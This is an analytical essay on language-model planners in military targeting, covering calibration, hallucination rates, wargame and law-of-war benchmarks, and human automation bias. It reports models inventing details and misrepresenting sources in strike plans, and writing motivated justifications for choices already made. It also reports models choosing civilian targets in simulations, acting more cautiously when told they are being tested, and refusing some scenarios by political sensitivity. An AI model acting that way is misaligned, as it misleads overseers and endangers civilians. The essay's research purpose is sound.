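When a planner built on a language model prints "95% confident" beside a claim, that figure is generated text like the rest of its output. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that language models learn how people express confidence but not how reliable those expressions are. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is correct, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. The printed figure therefore means little until someone has checked it against a record of past claims.

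The simplest comparison is a reliability curve. An analyst groups past claims by stated confidence and plots the share in each group that proved true. With perfect calibration the points lie on a diagonal line, and with overconfidence they fall below it. Here is an invented record of 200 claims:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Proved true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 75 | 20 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 points |

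Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of claims in each group. Here it is (100 × 20 + 100 × 0) ÷ 200, or 10 points. That average can look tolerable even though the gap is 20 points among the claims a commander is most likely to trust. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another weakness of the measure. If a planner gives every claim 75% confidence and 75% of them are true, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence figures don't help identify the false ones.

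The Brier score is calculated claim by claim, as the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A true claim at 95% scores 0.05², or 0.0025, and a false one scores 0.95², or about 0.90. The 100 claims at 95%, of which 75 are true, therefore average 0.23. Stating 75% for all of them would have scored 0.19. Stating 50%, which expresses complete ignorance, would have scored 0.25, only slightly worse than the overconfident planner.

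*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses an "overconfidence rate", the share of wrong answers among those above a chosen confidence level. This simpler measure may be the best one for someone about to act on a claim. In the invented record, the rate is 25% for claims made with more than 90% confidence.

Real models vary widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a certain place on a certain day. The best two models had Brier scores of 0.103 and the worst 0.367, where lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score about 0.19, and five models did worse. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The worst model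 was one of the newer ones, so a force can't assume that an upgrade will improve calibration.

### Which way the error rates are moving

Models have rapidly improved at answering factual questions from memory. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 difficult questions, giving one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining. On a scale from −100 to 100, the best model scored 4.8. When GPT-5 failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time, rather than abstaining or giving a partial answer. For Grok 4, the figure was 64%. A year later, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 54 and the lowest rate of wrong answers was 4%, even though the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

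The most knowledgeable models are not always the most cautious. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on that test, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered about seven in ten wrongly rather than abstaining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the same underlying model abstained less often than its predecessor, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

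A strike plan should rest on documents, not on a model's memory. Anthropic found that the new model misrepresented the contents of files and earlier messages significantly less than previous ones did. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for long documents. Roig, who works for an AI vendor, generated documents from a database so that the right answer to every question was known, then tested 35 models whose weights anyone can download. Some questions asked about people or things that the documents never mentioned. With about 32,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), the best model made up answers to 1.19% of these questions, and other strong models to 5–7%. At 200,000 tokens, every model tested made up answers to more than 10%. The newest models may do better, but giving a machine planner the entire intelligence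 file could lead it to invent more facts.

Some error rates have hardly changed. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. The rates for five recent models ranged from 3.63% to 5.02%, while the best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%.

Expected harm is a forecast, and models forecast poorly without access to current information. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models about events that betting markets had covered. Four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better), against about 0.216 for a forecaster who always gave the average frequency of "yes". Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones.

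Systems that can look things up do much better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best score on its benchmark improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, a limitation the institute acknowledges. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. Even if the systems do match superforecasters, they do so on public questions about which much has been written, whereas a strike on a back-street workshop may depend on one patrol report.

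### Following the errors through a plan

Suppose a language model drafts the plan for the night strike on the workshop, with 12 expected casualties in the apartment block next door.

A machine-drafted strike plan opens with a summary of a week of surveillance, which includes the sentence "At 21:40 on Tuesday, three men carried crates into the workshop." The surveillance log mentions men and crates on Tuesday, but gives no time and no number of men. The precise details make the sentence convincing to a reviewer, but they shouldn't, because models can invent such details. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests, some of them impossible, and the models' inventions came with version numbers, quotations from manuals and troubleshooting tables. The lack of a caveat doesn't show that a detail is real either, since even the three models that invented least hedged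 only 29% of their inventions. To find the error, the reviewer has to check the time and the number of men against the log.

The plan then states that the residents have left and links to report 114. The report exists, but it describes an order to evacuate the district and doesn't mention whether anyone obeyed. Because the link works, software that only confirms that links open would miss the mistake. A reviewer can find it only by reading the report and asking whether it would support the sentence on its own. Inventing a source is a different failure and needs a different check. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), AI systems fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited, while an earlier benchmark found that the cited page supported the claim between 78% and 94% of the time, depending on the system.

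Such errors can build up when several programs pass text to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced mistakes through three systems in which some AI agents search, others take notes and another writes the final report. Agents that condensed a single document made mistakes in about 1–15% of sentences. An agent that combined all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62% of sentences, a figure that includes missing citations as well as inventions. An order to leave can become "residents told to leave" in one summary and "block evacuated" in the next, without either change looking outrageous on its own.

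Next, the casualty estimate needs the number of residents. The building's record leaves that field blank, and the planner enters 20 when the true number is 60. The night estimate falls from 12 to 4, which would bring it below a casualty threshold of 5. The reviewer can't tell from the figure alone that the planner invented it. Roig tested for this kind of error by asking about fields that particular documents did not contain. Showing the original record beside each figure would reveal the blank field. Running the planner again may also help, because an invented figure can change between runs, as Kalai's three birthdays did, though getting 20 twice wouldn't prove that the figure had a source.

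A stale record is harder to catch because nothing in it is invented. For example, a patrol might report in March that a block is empty, and a plan written in May might state that it is still empty. The source is genuine and the wording matches it, so the reviewer needs to see when someone last observed the block, rather than when someone last updated the database. Published hallucination rates may not cover this kind of error. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats stale information as a separate problem. A planner with a hallucination rate of zero could therefore still get people killed by relying on an old record.

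The last document, a legal memo, cites the right articles, describes the precautions and concludes that the harm would not be excessive. But the planner had already ranked the night strike first because it scored highest on speed, and wrote the memo to justify that choice. The reasoning looks sound to a reviewer and may be legally correct, but it isn't why the planner recommended the strike. The reviewer can test for this by doubling the number of residents in the scenario. If the planner recommends the same strike and rewrites the justification, the memo's reasoning did not determine the recommendation.

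AI developers have begun to measure related behaviour. Anthropic tracks "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches conclusions that suit its task and would reach different ones for a different task, and "unfaithful thinking", in which a model's private reasoning would surprise someone who had seen only its answer. Its new model showed slightly more unfaithful thinking than one recent predecessor and less than two others. Legal training does not protect people from being misled by polished text either. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that prominent law firms were still filing court documents with hallucinated material in April 2026.

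### What 95% confidence costs

The casualty estimate for a strike depends heavily on how well the planner's confidence is calibrated. Suppose a strike is expected to cause 12 casualties if the block is full and none if everyone has left. If the planner is 95% confident that everyone has left, the expected number of casualties falls to 5% × 12, or 0.6. If such claims are true only 75% of the time, the right figure is 25% × 12, or 3. Over 200 similar strikes, the planner's estimates would total 120 casualties, while the right total would be 600.

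| | 95% of such claims are true | 75% of such claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| Expected casualties per night strike | 0.6 | 3 |
| Occupied blocks hit in 200 strikes | 10 | 50 |
| Expected casualties in 200 strikes | 120 | 600 |
| Casualties avoided by striking in the daytime | 80 | 400 |

The last row shows the effect on precautions. Attacking an occupied block by day would cause 4 casualties instead of 12, so moving the attack to daytime prevents 8 casualties if the evacuation claim is false. A staff that accepts the 95% figure will estimate the benefit of a daytime attack at only a fifth of its real value, and may not choose it.

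Nobody would notice this from one strike or a few, because three times out of four the block is empty and the planner looks right. Both estimates are also below a threshold of 5, so neither would send the decision to a higher commander.

A planner's confidence can become misplaced when it is used in a different war, even if the planner itself has no fault. Suppose a program reports an evacuation when it detects no phone activity in a block that has received a warning. Phones are silent in 90% of empty blocks and in 20% of occupied ones, where people have switched them off or have none. In the first war, 800 of every 1,000 warned blocks are empty. The program reports 720 of these as evacuated, along with 40 of the 200 occupied blocks, so 95% of its reports are true. In the second war, the roads are cut and only 400 of every 1,000 warned blocks are empty. The program reports 360 empty blocks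 and 120 occupied ones as evacuated. It reads phone signals as well as before, but only 75% of its reports are true because more of the warned blocks are still occupied.

The signals can also change, for example when a power cut leaves people unable to charge their phones. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* notes that a model's assessment of its own accuracy, even where it is informative, gets worse when conditions shift. A good average score is also little assurance that a model will do well on a particular kind of question. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.129 on weather questions and 0.229 on geopolitical ones, while four of the other five models did best on geopolitics. There were only about 34 geopolitical questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but nobody could have predicted the pattern from the models'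 overall scores.

### Errors with a common source

Overconfidence about evacuations lowers every estimate of civilian harm, so the errors add up over 200 strikes. They would cancel out if half were overestimates and half underestimates.

Even the total becomes harder to predict when the errors share a source. If each of the 200 evacuation claims has an independent 25% chance of being false, between about 38 and 62 will nearly always be false. Suppose instead that the strikes are split evenly among four districts, and every claim in a district depends on a single data feed with a 25% chance of being wrong. The average is still 50 false claims, but there is a 32% chance of none and a 26% chance of at least 100, which would mean 1,200 casualties or more. Because each district has its own feed, a commander who finds no false claims in the first district learns almost nothing about the other three.

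For the same reason, a second program may not provide an independent check. If two programs each wrongly report an evacuation for one occupied block in ten, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong for one occupied block in 100. If both rely on report 114, they will make the same errors, so both will be wrong for one occupied block in ten, and their agreement will make the mistake more convincing.

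Different models can make the same errors even when they haven't read the same report, because they learn from similar text. Li and colleagues found that the sizes of different models' errors on the same question had an average correlation of 0.42 for older events and 0.62 for events after a mid-2025 cutoff. Part of that correlation arises because some questions are hard for every model. Still, a force that buys three planners from three companies shouldn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation. Having a person look at the block would provide better evidence than adding a fourth program that reads the same file.

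### How far retrieval, source links and abstention help

Developers can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that a planner doesn't have to work from memory. It can retrieve documents, link each claim to its source and abstain when it finds nothing. Each of these measures reduces the problem.

On a deliberately hard test by Fan and colleagues, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims that were hallucinated from about 60% to about 30%. They held conversations with models about law, medicine, research and programming, and checked whether the cited sources supported what the models wrote. In the errors that remained, the source was often real but didn't contain the detail, as in report 114. Errors also became more frequent later in a conversation, because the models built on their own earlier mistakes. This is a concern for any staff that refines a plan through a long exchange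 with the same program.

Source links help only if a person or program checks them. Software can do part of this work. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a method that extracts each claim with its citation, fetches the source and scores how well the two match. Getting models to cite their claims adequately in the first place is harder. When Hirsch and colleagues told the main agent not to use unsourced information, and gave it original passages instead of another agent's notes, the share of claims with adequate citations rose by only 5%. Turning off the randomness in a model's output, another popular remedy, does not solve the problem either. Roig found that it gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but that most models made up fewer answers with some randomness left on.

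Abstention has the strongest results. The lowest rate of wrong answers fell to 4%, which shows that a model can learn to decline instead of guessing. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence more accurately. Most of the model's remaining errors were then low-confidence, and confident errors fell to less than a tenth of their former rate. A reviewer can use the stated confidence to decide which answers to check, although the training doesn't make the model more knowledgeable.

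How often a planner should abstain depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be, and developers can build that harm into its training and tests as a penalty. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k*, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). With a one-point penalty, as on the Artificial Analysis test, that threshold is 50%. A planner that should report an evacuation only when it is at least 95% sure would need a 19-point penalty. Someone has to choose the penalty, then check in the current war that the planner is right about 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence.

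None of these measures would have caught the March patrol note, which was a genuine source, correctly linked and confidently stated. Abstention also moves work back to people. When the planner leaves the number of residents blank, the staff should keep using the estimate of 12 until someone has looked at the block. But if most fields come back blank on a busy night, there will be pressure to switch to a program that fills them in.

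## What tests of language models on targeting decisions found

A planner that reports every fact correctly and knows the rules of war could still recommend bombing a hospital. Even older models know these rules well. *ARMOR 2025* tested 21 models with 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and GPT-4o tied for the best score, 95.4%. But when GPT-4o had to act for governments at war in another experiment, it attacked a civilian target in about a third of the runs.

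### A simulated war with unlawful options

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated crises. Each model had 30 runs, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. In each run, six copies of one model governed six fictional countries, one of which had just launched a surprise attack on its neighbour. A run lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each copy chose up to three actions from a menu of 30, then read a summary of the consequences.

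Half of the actions were strikes: five on military targets such as an airbase, five on dual-use targets such as a bridge or a power station, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. The menu clearly described the effects. For example, the entry for the refugee camp listed "extensive civilian harm", so a model that chose it had not misidentified the camp as a military target. The instructions told the copies to treat their decisions as if they affected human lives, but did not mention the law of war.

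| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, but the strikes on civilian targets would breach the rule of distinction. Llama 3.1 was clearly worse than Gemini 2.5, while the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 could be due to chance. The region had no clear effect on the number of strikes on civilian targets.

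Gemini 2.5's 27 civilian strikes all came from five runs, an average of about five per run. Llama 3.1 also averaged about five in the runs where it made any. The models therefore differed mainly in how often they began attacking civilians, and much less in how many strikes they made once they had begun.

Civilian strikes also became more common as the war went on. The chance of at least one on a given turn rose from 2.5% in turns 1–4 to 25.3% in turns 10–14. The experiment can't show why, because by the later turns the war was worse, the record each copy had to read was longer, and some copies had seen others attack civilians.

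Drinkall acknowledges that offering the models so many strike options may have encouraged aggression. Choosing at random would have produced more than 40 civilian strikes per run, so all three models avoided civilian targets most of the time, but not reliably. No competent staff would put a refugee camp on a real list of options, but a planner that writes its own options is not limited to such a list.

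### Casualty scores fixed in advance

Drinkall also tried to measure how much civilian harm the models would tolerate, by assigning a fixed number of casualties to each kind of dual-use or civilian target. A bridge counted as 5, a railway station as 30, a hospital as 210 and a residential area as 221. Each number is the average death toll of three especially deadly events from the previous ten years. The three tolls for hospitals were 471, 100 and 60, so one event accounts for most of the average. Drinkall lists the value for a refugee camp as 86 in one place and 64 in another.

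The average per strike rose from 16.5 in turns 1 to 4 to 27.7 in turns 10 to 14. The rise reflects only a change in the kinds of target, not a growing tolerance for civilian deaths. The menu did not show the numbers, and a model can raise the average without estimating or weighing any casualties. For example, ten attacks on bridges average 5, and replacing one bridge with a residential area raises the average to 26.6.

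The scores therefore can't measure judgments of proportionality. In the workshop example, attacking by day would reduce the expected casualties from 12 to 4, but a fixed value would be the same at any hour. The experiment also assigns no casualty value to strikes on military targets, although those are the strikes for which a commander most often has to weigh civilian harm. Drinkall presents the values only as a way to compare models, and they are useful for that. By this measure, all three models moved towards worse targets, and Llama 3.1 chose the worst ones on average.

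### Plans for real battles

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models write their own plans for 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and people removed. One scenario resembles the 2008 battle for N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. The model commands government troops and has to reopen a supply road cut by rebels in a six-storey building. Some of the rebels are children, and a maternity hospital behind the building shelters more than 800 people.

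Three military lawyers broke the legal principles down into checklists. Three language models then judged each plan against the checklists by majority vote. A model's compliance score is the share of legal constraints it respected when a scenario tested them.

| Model | Compliance | Scenarios it refused | Constraints it mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% | 84.1% |
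| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% | 25.4% |

The last three are small enough to run on a laptop. The researchers tested all nine in January and February 2026, and stronger models have since appeared, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

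The 92.0% score is the share of constraints respected, and a plan may have to respect several, so the share of lawful plans may differ. If each plan involved five constraints, and the model had an independent 92% chance of respecting each, about 66% of plans would respect all five.

Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%, and restricted weapons 11%. These shares mostly describe the small models, which probably committed about two-thirds of the violations. According to Li, Wang and colleagues, the small models often ordered strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without any sign that they recognised these as protected. The leading commercial models made subtler mistakes that a reviewer would find harder to catch, such as misjudging proportionality when a plan had several competing aims.

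### What refusals show

Some models declined to write a plan, but Li, Wang and colleagues don't consider frequent refusals a sign of caution, because they found refusal and compliance completely unrelated. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied less when it did answer. The commercial models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. That suggests the refusals depended on political sensitivity rather than the law.

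Across all nine models, however, those that refused more also tended to comply more, with a rank correlation of about 0.85, because the small models rarely did either. "Completely decoupled" is therefore too strong, but the results do show that a refusal rate can't replace a test of the plans themselves. Refusals also make the scores harder to compare. GPT-5.4 Pro declined 25 scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 declined 11, so their scores come from partly different sets of cases.

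### Missing reports, compressed models and explicit reasoning

Li, Wang and colleagues imitated the uncertainty of war by deleting sentences from the scenarios or replacing facts with conflicting reports. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6's plans scored 0.84 for tactical quality with the full text, 0.74 with 40% of the information missing, and 0.52 with 60% missing. Conflicting reports lowered the score more, to 0.48 when 40% of the facts were in conflict.

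When information was missing or contradictory, the models usually did not become more cautious or ask for clarification. If the text gave troop numbers but no longer mentioned nearby civilians, they often based the plan on a simple comparison of numbers. When two reports disagreed, they tended to follow one and ignore the other. In a strike plan, that could mean accepting a report that a block is empty and ignoring another that it is full of people.

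But these scores measure only tactics. The marking scheme gives points for choosing targets, allocating forces, timing, and protecting one's own troops, and none for protecting civilians. The fall from 0.84 to 0.48 therefore doesn't show how many more unlawful attacks the models proposed. Legal compliance quite possibly fell too, since a model can't protect a hospital it hasn't been told about, but the study gives no figure for that.

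Developers can make a model fit on a small computer by storing its numbers less precisely. Li, Wang and colleagues compressed the three small models from 16 bits per number to 4. Compliance fell from 35.0% to 12.0% for Phi-3 Mini, from 38.5% to 14.5% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 31.0% to 7.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. Tactical quality fell proportionally less in each case. A force that tests the full version of a model and then installs a compressed one may therefore get plans that comply with the law much less often, without an equally obvious drop in tactical quality. Even after compression, the models took an average of 17 to 20 seconds per plan on a gaming laptop, well over the study's five-second limit. The researchers did not compress the larger models, which may be less affected.

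Five of the models have a built-in reasoning mode that lets them work through a problem in writing before they answer. Using it raised their compliance slightly, by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching 94.5%. The researchers suggest a simple alternative, telling a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. This seems worth trying, but the experiment did not test it.

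### What a checklist can miss

*WARBENCH* marks proportionality with a checklist, written by three lawyers, that uses past cases to compare the expected advantage with the expected harm. This makes marking consistent, but the lawyers decided in advance what counts as excessive. Experts disagree widely about that, so other lawyers might have written a different checklist. A high score shows that a model's plans fit these lawyers' checklists, which is informative for clear violations but much less so for close cases.

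DeepSeek-V3.2's plan for the maternity hospital scenario discusses proportionality at length and forbids tanks to fire at the rebels' building, because the building might collapse onto the hospital. But the plan also tells snipers to shoot at fuel cans on rebel vehicles. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that some of those vehicles could be in the courtyard beside the hospital, where exploding fuel might kill the people the plan is supposed to protect. The plan would still get credit on a checklist for discussing proportionality and for not shelling the building.

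The plan requires troops to confirm a hostile act before firing at armed fighters, some of whom are children. The researchers also criticise this requirement as tactically paralysing. A military lawyer might call it a sensible precaution, so even a careful expert reading doesn't settle whether it is a flaw.

GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 graded the plans, and all three were also among the models under test. Majority voting limits how much a model can favour its own plans, but it doesn't help if all three make the same mistake. The researchers checked five possible judges against human experts on 27 scenarios. The judges agreed with the experts 88.9% of the time on average with the lawyers' checklists, and 71.1% without them. That supports using checklists, but the sample is small, and the rates at which the judges wrongly rejected lawful plans seem to be based on 13 cases.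 Even the best judges disagreed with the experts on two of the 27 scenarios, so the gap of 3.5 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro may mean very little.

### Newer models and a different task

The best evidence on models released since mid-2026 comes from a test of staff work that precedes targeting decisions. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models long files about invented crises and asked for a mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Military planners had written 1,257 requirements for the answers. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which also builds planning software for the Pentagon.

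The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the 16 main models, the success rate was 58% for points that a single document stated and 33% for points that a planner had to infer. Models did worst, at 31%, on listing what the commander still needed to find out before deciding. This is worrying for precautions, because a staff that doesn't notice a missing fact won't send anyone to check it. About six in ten failures were omissions, which a reader who checks each sentence for errors would miss.

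The models also made some of the mistakes the planners had anticipated, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, but still averaged 3.1 per analysis. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off nine analyses mid-sentence, including all of those for one of the ten crises, so a staff relying on that model could be left without a complete analysis during an emergency.

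Newer models are better at this work. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.115 higher than GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.12 higher than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. But Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not test whether a proposed attack was lawful, so their results can't show whether compliance has risen since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0%. Some improvement is a reasonable guess, given how far the large models were ahead of the small ones.

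Wargames show no clear sign of progress either. Drinkall adapted the design of a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. In that study, every model escalated at first and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put newer models in charge of opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. Under pressure, they sometimes reduced the violence but never made concessions or withdrew, according to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The games differ too much to calculate a trend.

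### Whether the same case gets the same answer

Consistency is one of the attractions of a machine planner. Jensen and colleagues tested it by asking eight models each question five times. In questions about how far to escalate a crisis, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. A stricter set-up might give steadier answers, because the researchers left some randomness in the models' output and shuffled the order of the options, though that order shouldn't affect a decision about nuclear weapons.

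The choice of model also mattered. ERNIE 4.5 chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% of its answers and GLM-4.7 in 23%. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose use more than 1.9% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. There may be good strategic reasons to advise countries differently, so this alone doesn't prove bias.

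In a cleaner test, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, described violations of international law, swapped the names of the attacker and the victim, and compared the models' two legal analyses. All seven models, whose weights anyone can download, treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones. On a 15-point scale of unequal treatment, the difference between these groups ranged from 0.50 for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. Sometimes a model refused to analyse the case, or rejected its premise, in only one of the two versions. Drinkall's simulation and *WARBENCH* both removed the names of real countries, which a planner in use would have. Removing them made the cases fairer to compare but hid this kind of bias.

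The language of the prompt can also affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in four languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

Models may also behave better when told that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war. Half of the prompts included an extra sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3 on a 100-point scale, and every model's average fell.

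The reasons behind the answers changed too. Without the extra sentence, the chance of success had the greatest influence on the answers of 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the greatest influence for 12 of them. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall. Starting a war is a different decision from choosing a target, and the sentence is unusually blunt, but the result is still a reason to be careful with *WARBENCH*. Its sample prompt explicitly asks for a plan that addresses proportionality and the hospital courtyard, and a planner told only to reopen the road might comply less often.

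### No officers and no confidence figures

It is hard to say whether 92.0% is good, because Li, Wang and colleagues did not give the same scenarios to officers. A tired staff might do worse than Claude Opus 4.6, or experienced officers might avoid nearly all of its violations. Drinkall did not test human players either. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked four planners to mark some of the models' work but not to write analyses, because a single analysis can take a planning team a week or more. The four planners split evenly on 26 of the 190 items they marked.

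*AI Arms and Influence* describes a 2024 experiment in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 non-military questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers were fairly close to people's on average but varied much less. If the same holds for proportionality, several models could agree almost unanimously about a strike that would deeply divide officers.

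Neither Drinkall nor Li, Wang and colleagues measured calibration, so their results don't show whether a model's stated confidence would help a reviewer pick out its unlawful plans.

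## Whether human review catches the errors: experiments and real strikes

Armed forces usually answer doubts about machine planners by pointing out that a person approves each strike. This protects civilians only if the person notices when the machine is wrong. Reviewers may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it. They may also have no other evidence, in which case even an alert reviewer will approve a false record.

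### Experiments on automation bias

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed about 3%. Psychologists call these errors of omission, which happen when people stop looking because they expect the machine to alert them. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

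*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested the question in a national security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After a first answer, some received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

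In the experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. The effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short briefing on AI might therefore make an officer trust it more, though the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone.

Holbrook and colleagues simulated decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a drone's missile. A robot gave its opinion, which was chosen at random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

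Because the robot's advice was random, following it could only do harm. With a good adviser, the same readiness to switch would have helped. But deference can improve the average decision while making the review useless as a safeguard. If a reviewer working alone is right 70% of the time and a machine is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who always defers will be right 90% of the time but will catch none of the machine's mistakes.

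Reviewers' accuracy also depends on when they see the machine's recommendation. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants in criminal cases with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before forming their own judgment. The task was not military, but the result supports hiding a machine's recommendation until the reviewer has looked at the evidence.

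None of these participants had an officer's training or real lives at stake. Soldiers with both can still fail to overrule a machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the system had misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile, and the crew did not correct the error. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software.

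It is hard to tell from real strikes how often review works, because the public mostly sees the errors that reviewers missed. Suppose a target list contains 20 mistakes and reviewers catch 19. The public learns of one wrong strike, just as it would if the list had contained one mistake and reviewers had missed it. Telling these cases apart requires figures on the proposals that reviewers rejected, and neither the Israeli nor the US military appears to have published any for Gaza or Iran.

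### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed allegations of superficial review concern Lavender, the Israeli system said to have scored residents of Gaza. Yuval Abraham reported them in April 2024 in *'Lavender'*, published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

According to the officers, Lavender rated people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one stage it marked as many as 37,000 people. The army reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred, found the system about 90% accurate, and approved it for wide use about two weeks into the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male, and feeling like no more than a stamp of approval.

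If both figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. Checking their sex would have caught few of them. If 370 were women, removing them would lower the error rate only from 10% to 9.1% (3,330 of 36,630). The officers described mistakes involving police and civil-defence workers, relatives of fighters, and people who shared a fighter's name or used his old phone. Confirming that such a person was male would not have shown whether he was a fighter.

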